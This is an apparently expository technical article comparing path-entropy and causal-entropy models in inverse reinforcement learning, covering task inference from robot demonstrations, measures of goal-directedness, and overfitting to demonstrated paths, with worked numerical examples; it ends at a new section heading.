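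## What goes wrong when path entropy is maximised in a random environment?

The method that causal entropy replaced assigns probabilities to whole paths. For deterministic worlds, Ziebart and colleagues had shown in 2008 that a path's probability is proportional to e raised to its total reward, R(path). For random worlds they multiplied this by the transition probabilities along the path:

P(path) ∝ e^R(path) × ∏ₜ P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ).

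"Path model" means this formula from here on. It makes high-reward paths more probable whether the reward comes from good luck or good choices, even though the extra factor makes a path less probable if it needs an unlikely gust.

### Why the formula is exact without chance

Under the causal model, the log probability of an action is Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the immediate reward plus the expected soft value V of the next state. In a deterministic world, there is only one possible next state, so the expected value is just that state's V. When we add up the log probabilities along a path, every V after the first cancels, leaving R(path) − V(start), which is the 2008 formula. Gleave and Toyer prove this equivalence for a fixed start state.

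In a random world, the values don't cancel, because the next state may be better or worse than expected. Define the luck of a path as the sum of these surprises:

luck = Σₜ (V(Sₜ₊₁) − E[V(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ, Aₜ]).

The same addition then gives the path probabilities of the causal model:

P(path) = e^(R(path) − luck − V(start)) × ∏ₜ P(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ).

**The causal model subtracts luck from the reward, and the path model does not.**

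### A gamble

To find the probability of an action, the path model adds up the weights of all paths that begin with it. This changes how the backward pass treats chance:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)] in the causal model,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[e^V(s′)] in the path model.

The causal model values a gamble at its average payoff, while the path model uses the log of the average exponentiated payoff, which is never smaller and depends mostly on the best outcomes. Suppose an agent can take a safe payment of 2 or a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average payoff is 1, so the causal model predicts that the agent chooses it with probability e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.269. In the path model, the gamble's soft value is log(0.1e¹⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 7.70, which raises that probability to 0.997. The path model also implies that the agent wins 99.96% of its gambles.

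The table adds three variants that help to locate the error.

| Prediction | Probability of gambling | Probability of winning a gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model | 0.269 | 0.1 |
| Path entropy maximised over real policies | 0.337 | 0.1 |
| 2008 formula before its approximation | 0.207 | 0.482 |
| 2008 algorithm | 0.997 | 0.1 |
| Path model | 0.997 | 0.9996 |

The policy in the second row maximises the sum of path entropy and expected reward under the true odds. Because path entropy includes the entropy of the transitions, the gamble gets a bonus of 0.325 nats for its unpredictable outcome. Gleave and Toyer warn of this bias towards actions with uncertain outcomes, but it is mild here and doesn't grow with the size of the prize. The much larger bias in the last row comes instead from the path model's ability to change the odds.

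### Where the transition factor came from

Ziebart and colleagues derived the factor by imagining that the outcome of every action in every state is randomly drawn in advance and put in a list. Given the list, the world is deterministic and the exact formula applies. They then average the formula's predictions over all possible lists.

The gamble has two possible lists, one in which it wins and one in which it loses. The formula gives gambling a probability of 0.9997 under the first and 0.119 under the second. Weighting these by the chances of winning and losing, 0.1 and 0.9, gives the 0.207 in the table. This average is already mistaken because it describes an agent that has read the list before choosing. Such an agent almost always gambles when it will win and seldom when it will lose, so it wins 48% of its gambles even though the chance of winning is 10%. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues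 themselves criticised this use of future states, which lacks the causal model's worst-case guarantee and its interpretation as a softened form of optimal decision-making.

Computing the average over lists is generally intractable, so the 2008 paper approximated it by assuming that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that the formula's normalising constant is the same for every list. In the gamble, the two constants are about 22,034 and 8.4. Treating them as equal raises the probability of gambling from 0.207 to 0.997.

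### A wrong policy and altered physics

The path model makes two errors in the gamble. It predicts the wrong policy, in which the agent gambles far too often, and it changes the environment's dynamics so that the gamble nearly always wins. Together, these errors imply an average payoff of 9.97, although no policy can average more than 2.

Either error can occur without the other. The 2008 algorithm computes action probabilities from averaged exponentials but then runs the policy forward with the true transition probabilities. It therefore predicts an agent that nearly always gambles and wins a tenth of the time.

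Suppose instead that a robot moves between two squares with rewards of 2 and 0. Every action is equally likely to lead to either square, so the robot's choices make no difference, and both models correctly give every action the same probability. But the path model predicts that the robot will be on the better square 88% of the time, when the true figure is 50%.

### Forecasts and inferred goals

On the windy grid, a gust hits one move in 32. Suppose a gust would push the robot into water, and being wet lowers the soft value by 3. The path model multiplies the probability of each outcome by e raised to that outcome's soft value and rescales, which reduces the modelled chance of a gust on such a move to one in 624. A forecast made before the trip therefore contains too few slips, and too few of the detours to a brown square that follow them. If an observer updates the forecast after seeing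 the robot fall in, the model can still predict that it will go and dry off.

The altered odds also affect what an observer infers about the robot's goal. The path model makes the slip about 20 times less probable for a robot that dislikes water this much than for an indifferent one, so a slip in a demonstration counts as evidence that the robot doesn't mind getting wet. In the causal model, the wind's probabilities are the same under every candidate goal, so they cancel when the observer compares goals. A later section tests both models on an agent that slips.

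In the gamble, fitting the path model can badly distort the weight on payoff. Suppose an agent follows the causal model with a weight of 1 on payoff. It gambles 27% of the time, and its payoff averages 1.73. An observer then fits the path model to that average, with payoff as the only feature. At a weight of 1, the path model would predict an average of 9.97, so the fit reduces the weight to about 0.043. The observer wrongly concludes that the agent barely cares about payoff, and predicts that it will gamble 49% of the time. More demonstrations would not help, because the observed average is already exact.

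### A rigorous derivation

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the path model. They derive it for random worlds without the list argument or its approximation. Let q(path) be the product of the start and transition probabilities along a path, with no factor for the agent's choices. Among all distributions P over paths that match the observed feature averages, they choose the one that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q:

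D(P ‖ q) = Σ P(path) log(P(path)/q(path)).

This measures how much P differs from q. The solution is the path model, so it stays as close to the environment's dynamics as the feature averages allow. For paths of equal length, it is also the distribution closest to what a robot acting uniformly at random would produce.

The proof is sound, but it minimises over all distributions over paths, including those that no policy could produce. The distribution in the gamble example is one of these, because no policy can raise the gamble's chance of success from 10% to 99.96%.

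Now suppose we allow only distributions that a policy can produce. P(path) is then the product of the policy's action probabilities and q(path), so q cancels in the ratio:

D(P ‖ q) = E[Σₜ log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)] = −H(A || S).

Minimising the divergence is now the same as maximising causal entropy. **Snoswell and colleagues' objective gives the causal model as soon as the observer holds the physics fixed.**

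Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had already tried this objective in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, as an exact replacement for their 2008 approximation. Their backward recursion averages over next states inside the exponent, as the causal model does. The printed formula seems to be missing a logarithm, because it doesn't reduce to the paper's own formula for deterministic worlds. Adding the logarithm makes it the same as the causal recursion.

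The same problem and remedy appear in control as inference, which treats planning as inferring what an agent probably did, given that it did well. Among agents that choose at random and end up doing well, many took risks and got lucky, so exact inference favours risky actions. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) warns that the resulting agent might take extreme risks for any non-zero chance of a high reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference. The standard correction searches only over policies and keeps the transition probabilities at their true values. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) describes control as inference in this corrected form.

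The path model's policy could describe an agent that likes risk, but that would be a psychological assumption about the agent. Such an agent would still win only a tenth of these gambles.

### What the experiments support

Snoswell and colleagues also give an algorithm that computes the path model's predictions exactly. They tested it on FrozenLake, a four-by-four grid of slippery ice with holes. They measured error by taking the policy that is optimal for the learned reward and adding up, over all states, how much worse it does than the truly optimal policy. With 50 demonstrations, the exact algorithm had an average error of 55, against 634 and 597 for two earlier algorithms by Ziebart and colleagues.

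This is good evidence that anyone using the path model should compute it exactly. But both earlier algorithms approximate that same model, so the comparison doesn't show how the path model performs against the causal model. One of the proofs concerns a world where every action leads to every state with equal probability. The 2008 algorithm correctly predicts that the robot visits all states equally often there, but Snoswell and colleagues call this prediction incorrect because the path model favours the rewarding states.

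More demonstrations did not remove the error on FrozenLake. Snoswell and colleagues trace this to the demonstrating policy, which is optimal but reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes because the ice is slippery. When they removed the failed episodes from the data, the error fell to zero. One would expect this from a model that treats chance outcomes as the agent's choices, since the agent reaches the goal in every remaining episode. An observer could rarely filter the data this way, because telling failures from successes requires knowing the goal.

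### When the two models agree

The path-entropy and causal-entropy models agree exactly if the environment is deterministic, or if all possible outcomes of each action have the same soft value V. Otherwise the path model overvalues an action by log E[e^V] − E[V], which is roughly half the variance of V when the spread is small. The size of the error depends on how much the possible outcomes differ in value as well as on how often chance affects the outcome.

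The stakes are low in the earlier water example, where the robot chose between left and down. The causal model inferred a weight of −1.27 and gave "down" a probability of 0.23. The path model's results are close, at −1.16 and 0.24, even though it lowers the rate of gusts on a leftward move from 1 in 32 to 1 in 100.

With the same wind but higher stakes, the two models give very different predictions. Suppose the robot can walk ten steps beside lava, where any gust would push it in for a reward of −100, or take a safe detour with a reward of −2. The walk ends in the lava 27% of the time, so its expected reward is about −27, and the causal model gives it a probability close to zero. In the path model, the walk has a value of log(0.73 + 0.27e⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ −0.32 and a probability of 84%. Making the lava a thousand times worse would not change this figure, because the term for falling in is already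 almost zero. Gleave and Toyer describe this as a "log cost" for a good outcome, since the walk's value is almost exactly the log of the probability of avoiding the lava.

Road routing avoids the problem because a driver's choice of turn determines the next road. Ziebart and colleagues modelled Pittsburgh's roads as a deterministic MDP with more than 300,000 road segments, and Snoswell and colleagues did the same for Porto with 292,604. The path model predicts taxi routes well, but this is therefore not evidence about how it performs in random environments.

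The deterministic formula also underlies methods that learn rewards for simulated robots without a model of the environment. Gleave and Toyer note that one of these methods, guided cost learning, is well-founded only in deterministic environments, and that many key results for another, adversarial IRL, also require determinism.

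## How is the most probable task chosen?

An observer can infer a robot's task by listing candidates, predicting the robot's behaviour under each one, and comparing the predictions with the demonstrations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia pose this as a maximum a posteriori problem. The observer has an MDP without rewards, a set of demonstrations, and candidate tasks with a prior probability for each, and looks for the task with the highest product of prior and likelihood, where the likelihood is calculated with the causal model. The demonstrations have no labels, so the observer doesn't know which of them succeeded.

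### Failed attempts as evidence

Suppose a robot stands in water in the bottom left square of a two-by-two grid. The square above it is a brown drying square, the square to its right is plain, and the charger is in the top right corner. The robot has two moves. On each move, it tries to go up or right, but with probability 1/32 the wind pushes it down instead. A push against the edge leaves it where it is. Its task is to dry off and then recharge.

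The robot completes the task if it goes up and then right. If it goes right and then up, it reaches the same charger at the same time but is still wet, so it fails. Success therefore depends on the route as well as the final square. Vazquez-Chanlatte notes that the drying rule in general requires two bits of memory, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has already recharged while wet.

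Now suppose the robot goes up to the brown square and tries to go right, but the wind pushes it back into the water and its time runs out. Its two choices still reveal something about its task, because a robot that wanted to dry off and recharge would have made the same ones. A method that learns from labelled examples would need someone to mark this path as a failure, and would then learn only that the path is not part of the task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia begin with a similar case. They ask whether a robot that touches a red square in a windy world meant to do so, and answer "Probably Not".

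### Scoring a candidate

The robot receives a reward of 1 if its complete path satisfies the candidate task and 0 if it doesn't. It receives no reward along the way.

Success can depend on the route, so each soft value must be assigned to a history of moves instead of a square. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia unroll the MDP into a tree. At each move, the tree branches once for each action the robot could choose, then once for each possible wind result, so every complete path has its own leaf. The small grid has two moves, each with two actions and two wind results, which gives 4² = 16 leaves. Only one of them is a success for "dry off, then recharge".

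The soft Bellman equations then compute values backwards from the leaves. A leaf has a value of λ, the rationality coefficient, if its path satisfies the task and 0 otherwise. As before, the calculation averages over the wind's possible results and takes the log-sum-exp over the robot's actions. (One passage of the paper swaps these two operations, but its equations apply them correctly.) A larger λ makes the modelled robot favour success more strongly, and at λ = 0 the robot acts at random.

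The observer tunes λ until the modelled robot completes the task with a chosen satisfaction probability, p. Since this probability rises with λ, bisection finds the right value. For p = 0.9 on the small grid, λ = 4 gives 0.880, which is too low, and λ = 8 gives 0.937, which is too high. Trying 6, 5 and 4.5 gives 0.929, 0.915 and 0.901, and further steps lead to λ ≈ 4.47. At this λ, the modelled robot first goes up with probability 0.972 and, once on the brown square, goes right with probability 0.987. Raising the reward for success from 1 to 10 would give the same predictions with a λ one tenth as large.

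The next step is to compute the likelihood of the demonstration. The wind's probabilities cancel, so only the action probabilities matter. For the failed demonstration, these multiply to 0.972 × 0.987 ≈ 0.96. A robot acting at random would make the same two choices with probability 0.25.

Another candidate task is "recharge", which doesn't require the robot to be dry. Both first moves are then equally good, so the model gives each a probability of 1/2. From either square, the robot heads for the charger with probability 0.96, so the demonstrated actions have a probability of 1/2 × 0.96 = 0.48. The failed attempt is therefore twice as probable under "dry off, then recharge" as under "recharge", because a robot that only needs to recharge has no reason to prefer the brown square.

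Finally, the observer multiplies each task's likelihood by its prior. If "recharge" seemed three times as plausible as the alternative at the start, it would take two such demonstrations to make the alternative more probable.

### Which satisfaction probability?

The observer doesn't know p, the robot's true success rate. According to Vazquez-Chanlatte, the observer can assume a value for p when there are few demonstrations, or use the share of demonstrations that satisfy the candidate task when there are many.

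That share is unreliable when data are scarce, as in the small grid. The single demonstration fails both tasks, so the share is 0. Matching it would require λ to fall towards minus infinity, and the model would then describe a robot that avoids success. The probability of the demonstrated actions would fall to zero under both tasks. A failed attempt can support a task only if the observer assumes that the robot is reasonably competent.

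A run of successes causes a different problem. Even a perfect robot completes the drying task only (31/32)² ≈ 94% of the time, so if it succeeds in all five demonstrations, no value of λ can reproduce the observed 100% success rate.

### Compressing the tree

The unrolled tree grows exponentially with the number of moves. In Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia's first experiment, the robot has four actions and the wind has two possible results at each of ten moves, so the full tree would have 8¹⁰ leaves, more than a billion.

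Much of the tree is redundant. On the small grid, a robot that starts by going right can no longer complete the drying task, so nothing later in that branch can change the result. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia remove every branching point whose branches all continue in the same way, and merge identical parts of the tree. This reduces the small tree's 15 branching points to the four along the only successful route, two for the robot's choices and two for the wind's results.

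If n actions all have value α, their soft value is α + log n, so the algorithm corrects for each choice it skips by adding log n. It makes no correction for the wind, because the average of equal values is that same value.

The method avoids building the full tree first by writing each action as a string of bits and each gust as the result of coin tosses. For example, a gust with probability 1/32 corresponds to five fair coins all landing tails. A task is then a yes-or-no function of these bits, which can be represented as a binary decision diagram, a standard compressed form. The diagram's size grows at most linearly with the number of moves. The running time is polynomial in the number of moves, squares, actions and memory states, but it can double with each coin used to model the wind.

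The diagram for the full task in the first experiment has only 577 nodes, and the diagram for each of the eight candidates took two seconds or less to build. A simpler alternative is to add the time step and the task's memory to the state and apply the soft Bellman equations directly. The resulting table would have 2,560 entries for each memory state, making it larger than the diagram but far smaller than the tree. Neither approach helps if the task requires memory of the entire route, because the number of memory states then grows exponentially too.

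### Eight candidates and six demonstrations

The first experiment uses an eight-by-eight grid. The robot slips with probability 1/32, moving left instead of in the intended direction. It has ten steps to complete the task from the first section: recharge, avoid lava, and don't recharge while wet. Five of the six demonstrations succeed. The sixth fails because the robot keeps slipping left and can't dry off in time.

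The candidates are the three conditions that make up the task, every combination of them, and "true", the task that any path satisfies. The model predicts random actions under "true", so Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia used it as the zero point. They tuned each candidate's λ to match the share of demonstrations that satisfied that candidate.

| Candidate task | Log likelihood relative to random action |
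|---|---|
| Any path ("true") | 0 |
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Recharge | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 |
| All three conditions | 27 |

The true task has the highest log-likelihood even though one demonstration fails it. Its log-likelihood is 12 higher than the runner-up's, so the demonstrations are at least 4,000 times as probable under the true task, even if the logarithms are in base 2. Only a prior that very strongly favored the runner-up would reverse the choice.

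The conditions explain the behaviour much better together than separately. On their own, two of the three score worse than random action, and the three scores add up to −27. An observer who tested each condition separately and discarded the poor ones would have kept only "recharge".

For example, some demonstrations go through the water, even though the robot must then dry off. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia explain that entering the water is the best choice from the starting square, since a robot that stays out of it may slip left into the lava. If a candidate task leaves out the lava condition, the detour has no purpose. The causal model can connect the detour to the lava condition because it accounts for the risk of slipping at its true probability.

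The ranking may be sensitive to p. In an earlier version of this experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia set p to 0.9 for every candidate, and the true task scored 19 above random action, just behind "avoid lava and recharge" at 20. Duplicating two of the demonstrations in which the robot dried off put the true task ahead. The two versions may differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of p, but the change from trailing by 1 in the earlier version to leading by 12 in the later one is large.

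### One failed demonstration, two models

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia also compared the causal model with the path model that Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had used before. The only demonstration was a failed attempt at the true task. The horizon was 15 steps, the slip probability was again 1/32, and p was 0.9 for every candidate.

The causal model gave the true task more than three times the relative likelihood it gave "avoid lava", "recharge" or random action. The path model ranked the true task last, with log likelihoods relative to random action of −2.83 for "avoid lava", −3.16 for "recharge" and −3.17 for the true task.

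These three figures only make sense as base-2 logarithms. At p = 0.9, the path model gives a failed demonstration at least a tenth of the probability it has under random action, so the natural logarithm of that ratio can't be below −2.30, and all three figures are. In base 2, they correspond to factors of about 0.14, 0.11 and 0.11, which are all above a tenth.

The small grid reproduces the disagreement. The path model scores a demonstration only by whether it succeeds, and relative to random action a failure gets the factor (1 − p)/(1 − q), where q is the random satisfaction probability. The failed attempt scores as follows:

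| Candidate task | Causal model | Path model |
|---|---|---|
| Random action | 1 | 1 |
| Recharge | 1.92 | 0.19 |
| Dry off, then recharge | 3.84 | 0.13 |

The path model's factor is below 1 whenever the modelled robot does better than random, so under this model a failed attempt always counts against the task the robot was attempting, however sensible its choices were. The penalty is largest for the tasks that are hardest to complete by chance, which is why adding the correct drying condition lowers the score.

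In the published comparison, the true task ranks last, but only 0.01 behind "recharge". It matters more that all three tasks score well below random action. A single failed demonstration is also the worst case for the path model. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia write that the path model needs many more successful demonstrations than the causal model to infer the task in the first experiment, but they don't say how many.

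Both experiments use toy worlds and very few candidates, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia built from the conditions of a task they already knew. A later section covers how to find good candidates in a very large class. The two researchers also largely ignored the prior, although they consider a good one essential for avoiding overfitting. None of the candidates was a memorised list of the demonstrated paths, the kind of task that overfitting would favour. The experiments are good evidence that the causal model interprets slips more sensibly than the path model, but they don't test whether it overfits less.

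### Measuring how goal-directed behaviour is

The scores in the first experiment measure how much better than chance a task predicts the robot's actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use the same comparison for a different purpose. IRL asks which goal a system is pursuing, while their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), asks how strongly the system's behaviour points to a given goal:

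MEG = max over λ of E[Σₜ (log π_λ(Aₜ | Sₜ) − log(1/n))].

π_λ is the causal model's policy for that goal, n is the number of actions, and the expectation is over the system's actual behaviour. Suppose a mouse can go left or right and chooses the side with the cheese 80% of the time. Its MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2 ≈ 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. Since λ can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. Because λ is fitted, rescaling the reward has no effect, as in task inference.

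Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness has no objective measure. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and observers have to decide which of these goals to test. If the maze contains no cheese, every behaviour scores 0, so a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues concede much of this. They describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't mean a lack of goals.

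A system may also do badly because it lacks the necessary ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by scoring random performance as 0 and full use of the model's own capabilities as 1. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares an agent's moves in grid worlds with the optimal policy and probes its internal representations.

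One of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments is relevant to overfitting. An agent on a windy 4-by-10 grid had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When they widened the region from one square to four, the optimal policy's MEG for the true goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it. But when the algorithm searched for the goal that best predicted the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. They explain that the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true goal does. They note that any such measure must guard against goals that "overfit" a policy's behaviour. They do this by defining goals over variables that exclude the system's own actions, and they suggest penalising complex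 goals as an alternative.

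## Why does the best-fitting task overfit?

A task that lists only the demonstrated paths usually fits them better than the task the robot was attempting. This is easiest to see in the path model, where a task's fit depends only on the satisfaction probability p and the random satisfaction probability q.

### Two numbers for each task

Suppose all paths have the same length and every state offers the same number of actions. In the path model, each path's probability is proportional to the product of its transition probabilities, times e^λ if the path satisfies the task. For a robot that acts at random, each path's probability is proportional to the same product without e^λ. The path model therefore multiplies the random robot's probabilities by one factor for all successful paths and by another for all failed paths.

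The totals give both factors. Successful paths have a total probability of q for the random robot and p for the modelled one, so their factor is p/q. The same reasoning gives the factor for failed paths that the previous section used:

P(path | task) / P(path | random action) = p/q if the path satisfies the task,

P(path | task) / P(path | random action) = (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it does not.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues derived this result for the path model, and Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis restates it as Proposition 4.4.1. Dividing the first factor by the second gives e^λ, so λ follows directly from p and q:

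λ = ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(q/(1 − q)).

Suppose a deterministic world has 100 equally likely paths, 20 of which reach a goal. If the robot succeeds 90% of the time, each of the 20 is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 times as probable as it would be if the robot acted at random, and each of the other 80 is one eighth as probable. The score is quick to compute. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues needed 0.4 seconds on average to find q for a task.

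### How untypical of random action?

If N out of m demonstrations satisfy a task, their log likelihood relative to random action is

N ln(p/q) + (m − N) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

When the observed share of successes, N/m, equals p, this is m times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coins, one that lands heads with probability p and one with probability q:

KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

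The likelihood is then proportional to exp(m · KL(p‖q)). Vazquez-Chanlatte interprets this using Sanov's theorem, which implies that the chance of m random paths succeeding as often as the demonstrations is roughly exp(−m · KL(p‖q)). The best-fitting task is therefore the one for which random paths would be least likely to match the demonstrations' success rate.

For example, if nine out of ten demonstrations reach the goal, m · KL is 11.5 nats, which corresponds to a chance of 1 in 95,000. The exact chance that a random robot reaches the goal at least nine times is 1 in 238,000, so the approximation is rough with few demonstrations.

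The formula gives the same score to the opposite task, "don't reach the goal", because one demonstration in ten satisfies it while a random robot would satisfy it eight times in ten, a difference just as surprising as the one for the original task. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues exclude such tasks by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as random action, or p ≥ q. They give every remaining task the same prior probability, however complicated it is.

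### Learning from successes alone

In a deterministic world, a robot that always succeeds is equally likely to take any path in its task. If the task contains k paths, m demonstrations have a probability of 1/kᵐ. Tenenbaum used the same formula in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* to explain how people learn a concept from a few positive examples. He calls the result the size principle: among sets that contain all the examples, smaller ones are more likely, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

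The size principle assumes that the examples are a random sample from the concept. If someone instead picks objects without regard to the concept and a teacher then labels them, every set consistent with the labels has the same likelihood, regardless of its size. Demonstrations are closer to a sample from the concept, because the robot chooses its path to complete its task.

Without the size principle, successful demonstrations could never show that the robot has a goal. Three paths that reach the goal also satisfy "any path", the task that every path completes, so both tasks would explain the demonstrations equally well, even after a thousand more. With the size principle, the three demonstrations are 5³ = 125 times as probable under "reach the goal" as under "any path".

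People seem to reason this way. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, showed eight people random examples from an unknown set of numbers up to 100. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they overwhelmingly settled on powers of two, although all four numbers are also even. There are 50 even numbers in that range but only six powers of two from 2 to 64, so the size principle favours the powers by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. A Bayesian model with the size principle explained 91% of the variance in people's judgments, compared with 74% without it.

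Other work on task inference approximates the principle without a model of the environment. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) describes tasks as logical formulas made of clauses that must all hold. The clauses in a three-clause formula can hold or fail in 2³ = 8 combinations, which the method assumes are equally likely in advance. A formula with more clauses is more restrictive, so a demonstration that satisfies it counts as stronger evidence for it. However, this gives a clause that almost any path satisfies as much weight as a demanding one.

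### From a small set to a list

The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 also fit the rule "powers of two except 4 and 32". That set contains only the four examples, so the size principle gives it a likelihood about 5 times that of "powers of two", or (6/4)⁴. Tenenbaum mentions this rule as logically possible but psychologically implausible, and his model excludes it from its 5,083 hypotheses. An observer who allows every set of paths as a task has no such restriction to prevent overfitting.

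Vazquez-Chanlatte's thesis gives the general argument. Suppose one task is a subset of another and the same demonstrations satisfy both. The smaller task has a lower q because a random robot has fewer ways to complete it. At equal p, lowering q raises KL(p‖q) as long as q is below p, so the smaller task scores higher. Removing undemonstrated paths from a task therefore keeps raising its score until only the demonstrated paths remain.

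In the example with 100 paths, suppose the robot gives n different demonstrations, all of which reach the goal. "Reach the goal" has q = 0.20 and the list of demonstrated paths has q = n/100. The list's lead, in nats, is

n ln(0.20/(n/100)) = n ln(20/n).

| Different demonstrations, n | Lead of the list (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 5.7 |
| 7 | 7.35 |
| 10 | 6.9 |
| 15 | 4.3 |
| 20 | 0 |

With three demonstrations, the list is nearly 300 times as likely as the true task. This ratio peaks at n = 7 and falls to 1 at n = 20, when the list contains every path to the goal and is therefore identical to the true task.

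In practice, the robot will often repeat a route before it has shown all 20. If it picks routes at random, the list's lead reaches about 9 nats after 14 demonstrations and is still about 4 nats after 50.

The list predicts new behaviour badly. With three demonstrations and p = 0.9, it gives a 90% chance that the robot's next trip will repeat one of the three routes. If the robot reaches the goal 90% of the time and uses all 20 routes equally, the true chance is 13.5%. The list scores 1.9 nats higher than "reach the goal" on each demonstration, but about 2.7 nats lower on each new trip, on average.

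Mistakes in the demonstrations make the problem worse. Suppose the robot gives five different demonstrations and one misses the goal, and the observer sets p to the share of demonstrations that satisfy each task. The one that misses counts as a failure under "reach the goal" but as a success under a list of all five paths. The list's lead is then 10.8 nats, compared with 6.9 if all five had reached the goal.

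The causal model does not protect against overfitting in this example because it makes the same predictions as the path model in a deterministic world. The next section examines whether random dynamics lessen the overfitting.

### A useful shortcut for searching

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had already proved the subset argument as a theorem and used it to speed up their search. If several candidate tasks form a chain, each contained in the next, and the same demonstrations satisfy all of them, the smallest has the highest score, so the algorithm can skip the others without computing q for them.

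In one test, a robot already knew it had to recharge and avoid lava, and had to infer one more rule from five demonstrations. The algorithm chose among 930 candidates and computed q for only 172 of them. It found exactly the missing rule, "don't recharge while wet", in about 95 seconds.

This search maximises the score that favours lists, yet it did not overfit. This is probably because all 930 candidates were short logical formulas about the colours of squares, which are too simple to list individual paths. Restricting the candidates this way is equivalent to a prior that gives zero probability to everything else. It works if the true task has a short formula, but otherwise the observer can't find the task however many demonstrations there are.

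### Charging a task for its description

A less rigid remedy is to allow long descriptions but make them less plausible in advance. Vazquez-Chanlatte uses a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a task's description, so the observer looks for the task that minimises

surprisal of the demonstrations + θ × description length.

θ sets the strength of the prior. At θ = 1, with both terms in nats, the sum is the length of a two-part message that first describes the task and then describes the demonstrations to someone who knows the task.

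The thesis calls this a preference for tasks of small "size", meaning the length of the task's description, not the number of paths it accepts. For example, a small machine that checks whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s takes only 15 bits to describe in the thesis's encoding, although infinitely many strings pass the check. The likelihood favours tasks that accept few paths, while the prior favours tasks with short descriptions. A task that simply lists the demonstrations accepts few paths but has a long description, so its likelihood is high and its prior probability is low.

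Some preference of this kind is unavoidable when the class of tasks is infinite. As Vazquez-Chanlatte points out, no probability distribution can give infinitely many tasks the same positive probability.

In the example with 100 paths, naming one path takes ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats, so a list of three takes 13.8. Suppose "reach the goal" takes 10 nats, "any path" takes none, and the robot always succeeds and never repeats a route. The choice then depends on θ:

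| Prior strength θ | Choice when demonstrations are few | Demonstrations needed to choose "reach the goal" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The list | 20, when the two are identical |
| 1/50 | The list | 19 |
| 1/2 | The list | 6 |
| 1 | Any path (tied with the list at n = 1) | 7 |
| 2 | Any path | 13 |

With a weak prior, the observer prefers the list for a long time. At θ = 1, the observer never prefers the list to "any path", because naming a path in the task takes as long a description as describing it with no task, and the observer must still say which listed path each demonstration followed. With few demonstrations, the observer then concludes that there is no good evidence of a task. With a stronger prior, the observer takes longer to discover the true task and is no better protected against the list.

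The thesis's own experiments set θ to 1/50, which Vazquez-Chanlatte explains as a belief that the task needs little more than 50 nats to describe. The true task takes about 40, so the prior penalizes it by only 0.8 nats. In the example above, a prior this weak would favor the list for up to 18 demonstrations. However, the experiments also guard against overfitting through their search method, which proposes tasks with short descriptions first.

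The length of a description also depends on the language. If all chargers are yellow and the language has a word for yellow, the description of "reach a charger" is short, but if the language has only coordinates, the description must list every charging square and its advantage over a list of paths shrinks. A description-length prior therefore helps only if the observer's language can describe the robot's tasks briefly.

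Evidence from human learning also shows that fit alone is a poor guide. Tenenbaum compared people's judgments about numbers with a rule that always picks the smallest consistent hypothesis, which has the highest likelihood. The rule explained 47% of the variance, and the full Bayesian model explained 91%. In an earlier experiment, six people saw between 2 and 50 dots and guessed the rectangle the dots came from. Their rectangles extended beyond the smallest one that contained the dots, especially when there were few dots.

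These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the prior, because the full model also averages over many hypotheses. MAP inference has a prior but still chooses a single task.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia consider good priors essential against overfitting, and also want them for learning from only one or two demonstrations. But they warn that a prior can make the search arbitrarily harder by overriding the structure that the likelihood provides. For example, the shortcut for chains of tasks relies on the smallest task always scoring highest. With a description-length prior, a larger task can score higher because it is easier to describe, so the algorithm can no longer skip the larger tasks.

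## Does causal entropy reduce overfitting?

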